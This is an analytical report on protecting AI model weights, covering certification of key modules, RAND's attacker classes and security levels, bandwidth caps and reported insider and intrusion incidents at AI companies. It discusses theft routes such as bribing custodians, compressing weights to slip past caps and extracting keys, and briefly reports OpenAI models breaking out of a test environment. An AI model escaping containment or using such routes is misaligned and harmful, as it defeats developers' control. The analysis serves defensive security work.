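Certification can still support part of a bound. If a laboratory confirms that a module erases its keys after ten wrong PINs, a buyer has better reason to set N to 10. In the earlier formula, certification reduces δ, the chance that an assumption is false, but does not change the guessing probability ε.

Suppose that one module in ten has a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the counter, and that laboratories find half of these flaws. Manufacturers fix those, so 5 percent of certified modules still have such a flaw. If laboratories found 90 percent, 1 percent of certified modules would still have one, which is a thousand times the chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN in ten attempts. These figures are illustrative. Real ones would require counting the flaws that laboratories miss, and most of those are unknown.

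Neither scheme certifies the developer's staff, vets its custodians, or checks the policy that determines which servers receive a key, so even a module with no flaws can be part of a badly run system. A developer could buy a FIPS Level 4 module, authorize a thousand employees to use it, and leave the administrator's password in plain view without invalidating the certificate. Similarly, NIST lists NVIDIA's H100 among its active FIPS modules, but the H100's certificate doesn't cover the host computer that receives a model's decryption key or the service that releases the key.

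### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

Certification also largely assumes that approved algorithms are secure. FIPS testing compares a module's results with known answers, so it can show that the module implements an algorithm correctly but not that the algorithm is hard to break. If an algorithm turns out to be weak, every module that uses it keeps a valid certificate until the authorities change the rules.

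Two sets of findings in late 2026 made this more than a theoretical concern. The first was announced on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They withheld the methods and didn't name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

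The other findings are public and concern lattice cryptography, which underlies two of those newer standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Anthropic published four papers on November 30, 2026. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, and the fourth gives a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers found that this algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. That assessment covers the published lattice results, so it isn't evidence about the unpublished weaknesses in older algorithms.

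Developers can't tell from the joint statement whether their own key systems are affected. The most exposed step may be when a key management system encrypts the data key under a server's public key and sends it over a network. An attacker can record that message and try to decrypt it years later. If they succeed and have also copied the encrypted weights, they have the model. Symmetric encryption such as AES relies on different mathematics, so a weakness in public-key methods wouldn't necessarily help an attacker who has only the stored files.

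Switching to ML-KEM protects future messages, but few certified products support it. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA in December 2026, and six of those were for HSMs. A developer could buy one of the six, but waiting for its existing supplier might take much longer. If a new version came out in December 2026 and took 19 months to validate, as OpenSSL did, the certificate would arrive in July 2028, about a year after the date Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves.

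### Whether AI lowers the scores

AI models took part in both sets of findings, but the attack-potential table's points for time and expertise reflect what human attackers could do when the evaluator scored the product. If an AI tool does three months of expert work in two weeks and needs only a proficient attacker to direct it, the hypothetical attack on the HSM falls from 27 points to 16. The module could then pass no level higher than AVA_VAN.3.

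There is some evidence of such a change for software. In a June 2026 review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. A capability that a company restricts today could therefore be available to most attackers well before a five-year certificate expires.

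There is less evidence for attacks on HSMs, because exploiting ordinary software is different from extracting a key from a sealed module. An AI tool can't give an attacker the physical access needed to place a probe above a chip, but it could help with the analysis afterwards, which was mostly manual in the EUCLEAK attack. Evaluators can use the same tools to find attacks before a product goes on sale, so AI may also improve new certificates while weakening the basis of old ones.

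A developer can test how much a rating depends on scarce human skill by rescoring the attack with no points for time or expertise. The hypothetical attack keeps 11 points for the restricted manual, the three days of access and the specialized equipment, enough only for AVA_VAN.2. Limiting the attacker to less than a day near the module would stop this attack, unless the attacker found a faster version. To reach 25 points under this scoring, an attack would have to score close to the maximum on the other three factors, for example by requiring critical knowledge, difficult access and specialized equipment.

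## Expert-defined security levels for model weights

The security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describe a developer's security as a whole. They therefore cover the people who use a hardware security module (HSM) and the servers that receive its keys, which a certificate for the module does not. The levels run from SL1 to SL5 and are unrelated to the FIPS Levels. RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop, and asked experts how likely different attackers were to succeed. The experts' estimates are much rougher than the probabilities that a bound needs.

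### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
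| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker trying an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

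The budgets don't include what attackers already have. A state that has developed a way into a common product can reuse it at very little cost, so RAND warns against judging a system's security by the cost of building an attack from scratch. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Insiders are in the same attacker class as criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment. SL1 and SL2 therefore do not cover insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, so SL4 and SL5 must cover an insider who works for a state.

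RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND doesn't attach a probability to either phrase.

### How the experts estimated the chances

RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies. The others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included an attack in its list of 38 if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public.

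The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

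RAND then showed the experts draft scores, collected their corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done.

The table converts the scores for some of the main routes to a weight-decryption key into percentages.

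| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 20–40 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60 | 40–60 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
| Exploiting flaws in access-control code | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
| Extorting staff | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
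| Using side channels | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |

These percentages are judgements. Nobody counted how many attempts to bribe employees of AI companies succeeded and how many failed.

The estimates mostly assume a company with basic defences, so an amateur's 20 to 40 percent chance of cracking a password doesn't contradict the far lower chance of guessing a random PIN on a device that erases its keys. In these estimates, an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

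The lowest score, 1, covers too wide a range of probabilities to support a bound. It would apply to an attack with a 20 percent chance of success and to one with a 0.1 percent chance. Over ten independent attempts, the first has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 1 percent chance. The scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so a low score for an armed break-in may partly reflect reluctance.

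RAND's report is unclear about which attacker's chances the scores describe. Its explanation of the method refers to the most capable attacker in each class, but the note under the scores refers to an arbitrary one. The difference could be large in OC3, which includes both senior researchers with access to the weights and gangs that have no access.

The experts disagreed most about state attackers, side channels, physical access and the recruitment of staff, which are the threats that matter most for well-protected keys. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers.

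The scores are also becoming outdated. RAND marked the attacks it thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and attacks specific to AI. It didn't mark breaking physical hardware security, yet by late 2025 researchers were using less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers. That suggests the score for OC3, which includes data-centre technicians, is now too low.

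RAND has since used much the same method for the techniques behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it was likely to succeed. The report also separates levels for weights from levels for techniques, because a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for one and level 2 for the other. A developer that claims to have reached "SL3" should therefore specify what the claim covers.

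### Key access and insiders at each level

The scores partly determine which defences belong to which level. RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it prevents. For example, attackers up to OC3 score 1 for side-channel attacks, so defences against side-channel attacks start at SL4.

In the published scores, nine of the 38 attacks have more than a 20 percent chance of success only for OC4 or OC5 attackers (RAND's text gives the number as eight). A developer at SL3 may have no specific defence against these nine. If five of them each had an independent 5 percent chance of working for an OC3 attacker, the chance that at least one would work would be about 23 percent.

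| Level | Access to weights and keys | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption; access limited to relevant groups and logged; two login factors | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Keys in a key management system; hardware security keys for sensitive actions; logs that nobody can edit | Regular training and phishing drills, but no defence aimed at malicious insiders |
| SL3 | A few central copies; approval by several people for sensitive actions; no direct reading of the weights | An insider-threat programme; attack exercises that include insiders |
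| SL4 | Confidential computing; limits on output built into hardware; strong random passwords and keys | A more advanced programme; occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights; no alternative way to recover a key | Supervision of everyone near the hardware; personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

RAND points out that a user could get around SL3's ban on directly reading the weights by repeatedly calling a permitted function that returns one weight at a time. At a million calls a second, copying a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. Security staff therefore have to review what people could do by combining the permitted functions.

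The SL5 rule on key recovery removes the "break glass" route, but also means a developer could permanently lose its own key. RAND accepts this kind of drawback at SL5, where security takes strong priority over keeping the service running.

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently failed one time in ten, all of them would fail one time in 100 at SL3, one in 10,000 at SL4 and one in 100 million at SL5. RAND gives no failure rate for a layer, and real layers may not fail independently.

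The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

### The 2026 framework for SL3

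In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* expanded its earlier outline of SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from NIST's main catalogue of security controls for information systems. The controls address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible for organized criminals and insiders. In the 2024 scores, 29 attacks rated above 1 for OC3, so RAND has probably revised the list, the scores or the cutoff.

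RAND expects that developers can introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. This estimate seems plausible, since RAND thought in 2024 that developers could centralize the weights, reduce the number of authorized people and set up insider-threat programmes within a year. None of these measures was widespread at the time.

An auditor could check 262 specific controls more consistently than a general instruction to restrict access. However, a longer list doesn't measure the probability of theft, and SL3 isn't meant to stop a state attacker.

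### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is the most detailed document on the strongest attackers, though it is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, which RAND classifies as OC5.

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that developers probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so a developer could adopt all of them and still lack many of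 the controls that SL5 requires.

Developers must require two approvals for actions they define as sensitive, especially operations on protected weights and the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearance levels. Developers can enforce the rule by splitting a secret between people or by using an approval workflow, though an administrator may be able to bypass the workflow.

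Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the areas that house protected systems, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company rechecks those with the highest clearance every 13 months. But a private company can't see everything a government investigator can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state attacker and list this among their main open questions.

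The hardware requirements address weaknesses in today's confidential computing. Each AI accelerator must store its keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read. Tamper protection must cover the processor cores and memory where the weights are unencrypted, and it may erase the weights if someone interferes. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the host processor for some of their protection. Manufacturers must design these features into a chip before production, so developers need to request them years in advance.

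The draft requires links between buildings to be protected by at least two encryption devices in series. The devices must come from different suppliers and use modules validated at FIPS Level 3 or higher. The draft leaves open whether FIPS Level 3 is enough against such a capable attacker. The alternative is equipment with "Type 1" certification from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the draft describes as a higher standard. Only the government and its contractors have access to this equipment, so a private AI company might need the government's help to use it.

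### Secure inference data centres

In 2024 RAND wrote that no developer could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for the narrower purpose of running finished models while protecting them from the most capable states. RAND says developers can build these facilities with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. It uses data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that the protocols between the parts behave as intended. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software makes it harder for an attacker to introduce a malicious update, but it would seriously inconvenience a company that improves its inference code every week. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response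 and pilot projects. They still need detailed design and prototyping, so their security remains untested.

A data diode can't by itself prevent theft through the model's normal output. The facility has to send answers out, and an attacker who controlled the software could hide pieces of the weights among them. The remaining defence is to limit how much data can leave.

### Bandwidth caps

In the SL5 Standard, systems that can read the weights sit in isolated "weight enclaves", and hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each one. The cap still works if an attacker has a valid credential or has corrupted a whole quorum of custodians. The time needed to send a copy of the weights through it is

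time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte takes 93 days at one megabit a second and 25 years at ten kilobits a second. The draft leaves developers to choose a rate that suits the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

A bandwidth cap, like the old FIPS 140-2 limit on guesses per minute, has to be judged over the whole period of an attack. At one megabit a second, an attacker with a year of undetected access could send out almost four copies of the weights. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. At ten kilobits a second, five years of access would yield only about a fifth of the weights.

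An attacker who wants to stay hidden can't use the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes up 90 percent of a one-megabit-per-second link, copying a terabyte over the rest takes about two and a half years.

The limit comes from arithmetic rather than probability, but it depends on several assumptions, including that the attacker can't shrink the weights. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and an attacker could do the same before sending the weights out. An attacker might also use the model to train a much smaller imitation inside the enclave and steal that instead. The quarter-size copy and the 50-gigabyte imitation below are illustrative.

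| What leaves | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 93 days | 25 years |
| A copy at a quarter of the size | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| A 50-gigabyte imitation | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |
| A 32-byte key | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The cap also doesn't apply to physical media. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to use encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the limit, so a terabyte of weights may regularly be carried out of an enclave. If an attacker copies such a drive, sending its key through the capped connection takes only a fraction of a second. The drive's security therefore depends on the same key controls that the cap was supposed to back up.

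The calculation also fails if the model can leave by another route. An attacker who could send different parts of it through ten separate connections, each with its own one-megabit cap, would need nine days to extract a terabyte. A technician might also be able to replace the device that enforces the limit, or add a hidden radio transmitter. The draft's rules on shielding, escorts and wireless equipment are meant to prevent this.

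Thiergart and colleagues also assume that a model is much larger than the outputs it needs to send. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a one-megabit connection carries around 31,000 tokens a second and a ten-kilobit connection around 310. The slower rate might be enough for a small research team but not for a popular public service. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results.

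Experts have disagreed about limits on outgoing bandwidth since RAND's first interviews. Some called them an incredibly useful form of prevention with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Developers have nevertheless started to use them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, mentions that Anthropic's security measures include such limits.

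### Who checks a developer's level

No SL appears to have a certification scheme. RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Under the SL5 Standard, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this internal accreditation provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

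Outsiders can check some of a level's requirements. SL2 requires a review and a simulated attack by an accredited outside firm, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standards for ordinary cloud services. But SL4 also requires four independent layers of security around a model's weights, and FedRAMP High approval doesn't establish that a cloud provider has them.

A full certification scheme would need somebody to set requirements, check compliance and punish failures. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compares four options for AI developers.

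| Option | Who checks | If the developer falls short | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation, with voluntary government help | Mainly the developer | Market pressure only | Low | Low |
| Industry certification | Outside auditor and industry committee | Loss of certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Outside assessor | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
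| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors and testers | Penalties or suspension of operations | High | High |

The ratings are again judgements, this time by the report's own authors. They expect a voluntary industry scheme to set weaker standards, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. But companies that help write the rules may follow them more willingly and know better which rules are workable. A government scheme could cover every developer of high-risk models, including those that would not volunteer.

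The options also produce different kinds of evidence. Someone who assesses their own company may know its systems well but has a reason to rate them generously. An outside auditor can confirm that the company requires two approvals to release a key, and a penetration tester can try to release it with only one. The government-enforced option includes independent government penetration testing in its compliance checks, while under self-regulation the government could offer such tests to developers that want them.

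Even if 20 independent attempts by testers all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to attackers like the testers, and the testers are unlikely to have $1 billion and several years.

### Whether a level measures security

One could object that SLs confuse written policy with security. "SL3" refers both to a goal, stopping OC3 attackers, and to a list of measures that experts think will achieve it. A developer can complete the list without reaching the goal. Some of the measures are little more than statements of intent. At SL2, management must publicly support a security mindset, and at SL4, preventing leaks must take priority over the company's other goals. An auditor can verify that such policies exist, but the policies alone don't prevent someone from copying a key.

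RAND concedes much of this, warning that a prescriptive framework can shift an organization's attention from its particular needs to a predefined list. It also says that a single forgotten copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system.

The main argument for using levels anyway is that they help people communicate about security. AI companies have promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but when RAND wrote its report, their policies contained no concrete plans for doing so. Without a common reference, one company's idea of robust security could differ wildly from another's. That matters to outsiders because the public could bear much of the harm from a theft. RAND meant the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly claim only that levels help work out what protection a developer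 would probably need to stop a particular attacker.

Security levels are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving strength. If one employee alone can release a key that decrypts the weights, the developer doesn't meet SL3, and there is good reason to worry about insiders. If releasing the key takes two approvals, the developer meets that requirement, but the risk still depends on who the approvers are, how carefully they check requests and whether an administrator can bypass them. A claimed SL can therefore supply the "stated attacker" in a bound, but the probability has to come from other evidence.

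## The public record: controls and insider incidents at AI companies

Outsiders learn how AI companies protect their weights mainly from the companies' own documents and publicly known incidents. The documents list controls but rarely include measurements of how well those controls work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe some protection for weights, and Anthropic gives the most detail. None of the three appears to have published an estimate or upper bound for the probability that somebody will steal its weights.

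### How Anthropic controls access to weights

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help people build weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's report on the change describes how an employee gets access to model weights:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes it at the time.
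4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic calls this an automated system, which could mean that the second approval is enforced by hardware or by software that an administrator might bypass.

Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. These conditions would stop someone who copied a login token and tried to use it from home. They would do much less against malware on an approved laptop whose owner is logged in at the office, because that laptop meets all of them.

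Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and said it hoped they would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. By August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But Anthropic hasn't given a rate in bits per second for the traffic it allows, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

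The public record also lacks the number of people with access. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included removing persistent, high-privilege access to weights. In August 2026 it reported that it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it did not give the new number. That number matters a lot under a two-person rule. If each custodian independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.0045 percent with ten custodians and 0.46 percent with 100.

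Outsiders have reviewed some of these controls. Auditors examined the initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, and Anthropic hires penetration testers to attack its systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

The public account is still incomplete. The August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights but redacts caveats on six without identifying which, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. In the February report, the entry on two-party approval had a redacted footnote. The redactions may be sensible, since an attacker could probably use the missing details, but readers who want to rely on two-party approval can't tell what exceptions it has.

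From May 2025 to April 2026, a different ASL-3 safeguard, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons, did not run on traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Nobody stole weights through this gap, but it shows that an exception can leave a publicly announced safeguard off for some users for eleven months. A bound should include the chance of such a gap in δ, the probability that an assumption is false.

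### The attackers Anthropic excludes

Anthropic aims for ASL-3 to protect weights against most attackers, but it puts three kinds out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines a sophisticated insider as any insider, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

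That definition includes the custodians of a weight-decryption key. Two-party approval may well stop a single corrupt custodian, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole would. It is also unclear whether "access" means permission to log in or physical access to the machine. If it includes physical access, a cloud provider's technician is out of scope too, even though researchers have attacked server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

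According to Anthropic's (2026) policy history, the policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the wider exclusion took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as ASL-3. So despite the similar names, ASL-3 requires less protection than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

The exclusions are at least explicit. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently protect its weights against the most capable states and sophisticated insiders. If a developer named no excluded attackers, its claim would be harder to test and not necessarily stronger.

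### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers' safety policies commonly cover weight security. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it in 11 policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ in how much they reveal about who can access the weights.

OpenAI said in 2024 that access to stored research weights requires approval from several people, and that its research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI said it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These announcements concern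 containing models as much as preventing theft, although blocking unnecessary connections helps with both.

Some former employees describe a much weaker security culture than OpenAI's statements suggest. Five people familiar with the company said staff had warned for years about lax controls, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository contains no model weights, that its most sensitive work has separate access controls, and that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders and states. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. The warnings and the reply could both be accurate, because a company can restrict access to its weights and still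 leave its research notes exposed.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended protection roughly equivalent to SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole industry and did not describe the security Google had achieved.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to gain time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security fell short.

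The delay is stronger evidence of commitment to security than a policy document because it required a larger sacrifice. Amodei described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing protection good enough for the next model. Anthropic has moved dozens of staff to security and related work, is moving over 100 more, and has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights.

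Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number fixed is little evidence of how many remain. If the search found 95 percent of the issues, about 950 would be left, and if it found 99 percent, about 180. An attacker may need only one of these, though many may be harmless.

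### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, according to the code's text as quoted in METR's (2025) template for such frameworks. They must state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. An appendix calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a trusted platform module, or for alternatives that achieve the same aim.

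The code therefore sets a measurable strength for the cipher, the part an attacker is least likely to break. It doesn't set a maximum probability of theft or require a particular FIPS Level or Common Criteria rating for the device that holds the key.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for that protection or name a certificate. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project as saying that such laws don't require companies' practices to meet a minimum standard of quality. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good.

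SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft without such harm might therefore have no duty under this law to report it, so the public record may not include it.

### A conviction at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to benefit China. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from internal files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The uploads began in 2022, and a Google investigator first questioned him about an upload in December 2023.

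Ding had legitimate access to the documents, so passwords and encryption did not stop him. Google's monitoring of what left the company failed for well over a year. Google said in 2024 that it had strict safeguards against such theft and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement after its own investigation.

The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, not model weights. Converting notes to PDFs would not be a workable way to steal terabytes of weights, and limits on outbound data would probably catch the attempt. But an insider who can read a 32-byte key can take it out of the building in a PDF or on a piece of paper. This is the strongest reason to keep the key in a module that never reveals it.

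### Charges at OpenAI

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reports that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for an AI business starting up in Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

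That month, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone accessing model weights. The company said its recent actions showed that its security programme was identifying risks and responding decisively. Some former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised that the recorder had been found.

If the allegations are true, the route avoided OpenAI's digital access controls almost entirely. A recorder could capture a password read aloud or a discussion of who can approve access to the weights, but it couldn't copy a key from inside an HSM. The alleged searches pose a separate risk, because an internal AI tool that answers questions about staff could help an outsider choose which custodian to approach.

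### The intrusion at Anthropic

Also in October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said the agents reached salary records and internal messages, including Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. The two companies disagree about the rest. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

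The weights stayed safe, but this is weak evidence that the controls around them work. A company's business software and its model storage should be separate systems, and public accounts don't establish that the agents tried to get from one to the other. The intrusion shows how quickly an attacker could learn information useful in a later attack, such as who has access to the weights and how they request it. On November 2, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its own defences, so it evidently considered their methods useful.

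### Other incidents

Smaller cases involved access to AI companies' systems without any reported theft of weights. In 2023 an outside hacker stole details of GPT-4 from OpenAI. According to the company, the intruder saw only Slack channels open to all its staff. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

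In the remaining case, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026. The contractors could use the models but not copy the weights, so Anthropic could end the theft by cancelling the key.

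| Incident | Status of the claims | Route | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Jury conviction | Employee uploaded documents to a personal account | Not among the stolen trade secrets |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Criminal charges; not-guilty plea | Alleged hidden recorder and internal searches | OpenAI saw no sign of it |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic confirmed part of Cathedral's account | AI agents entered through third-party software | No, according to Anthropic |
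| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI confirmed access to Slack | Outside hacker | None reported |
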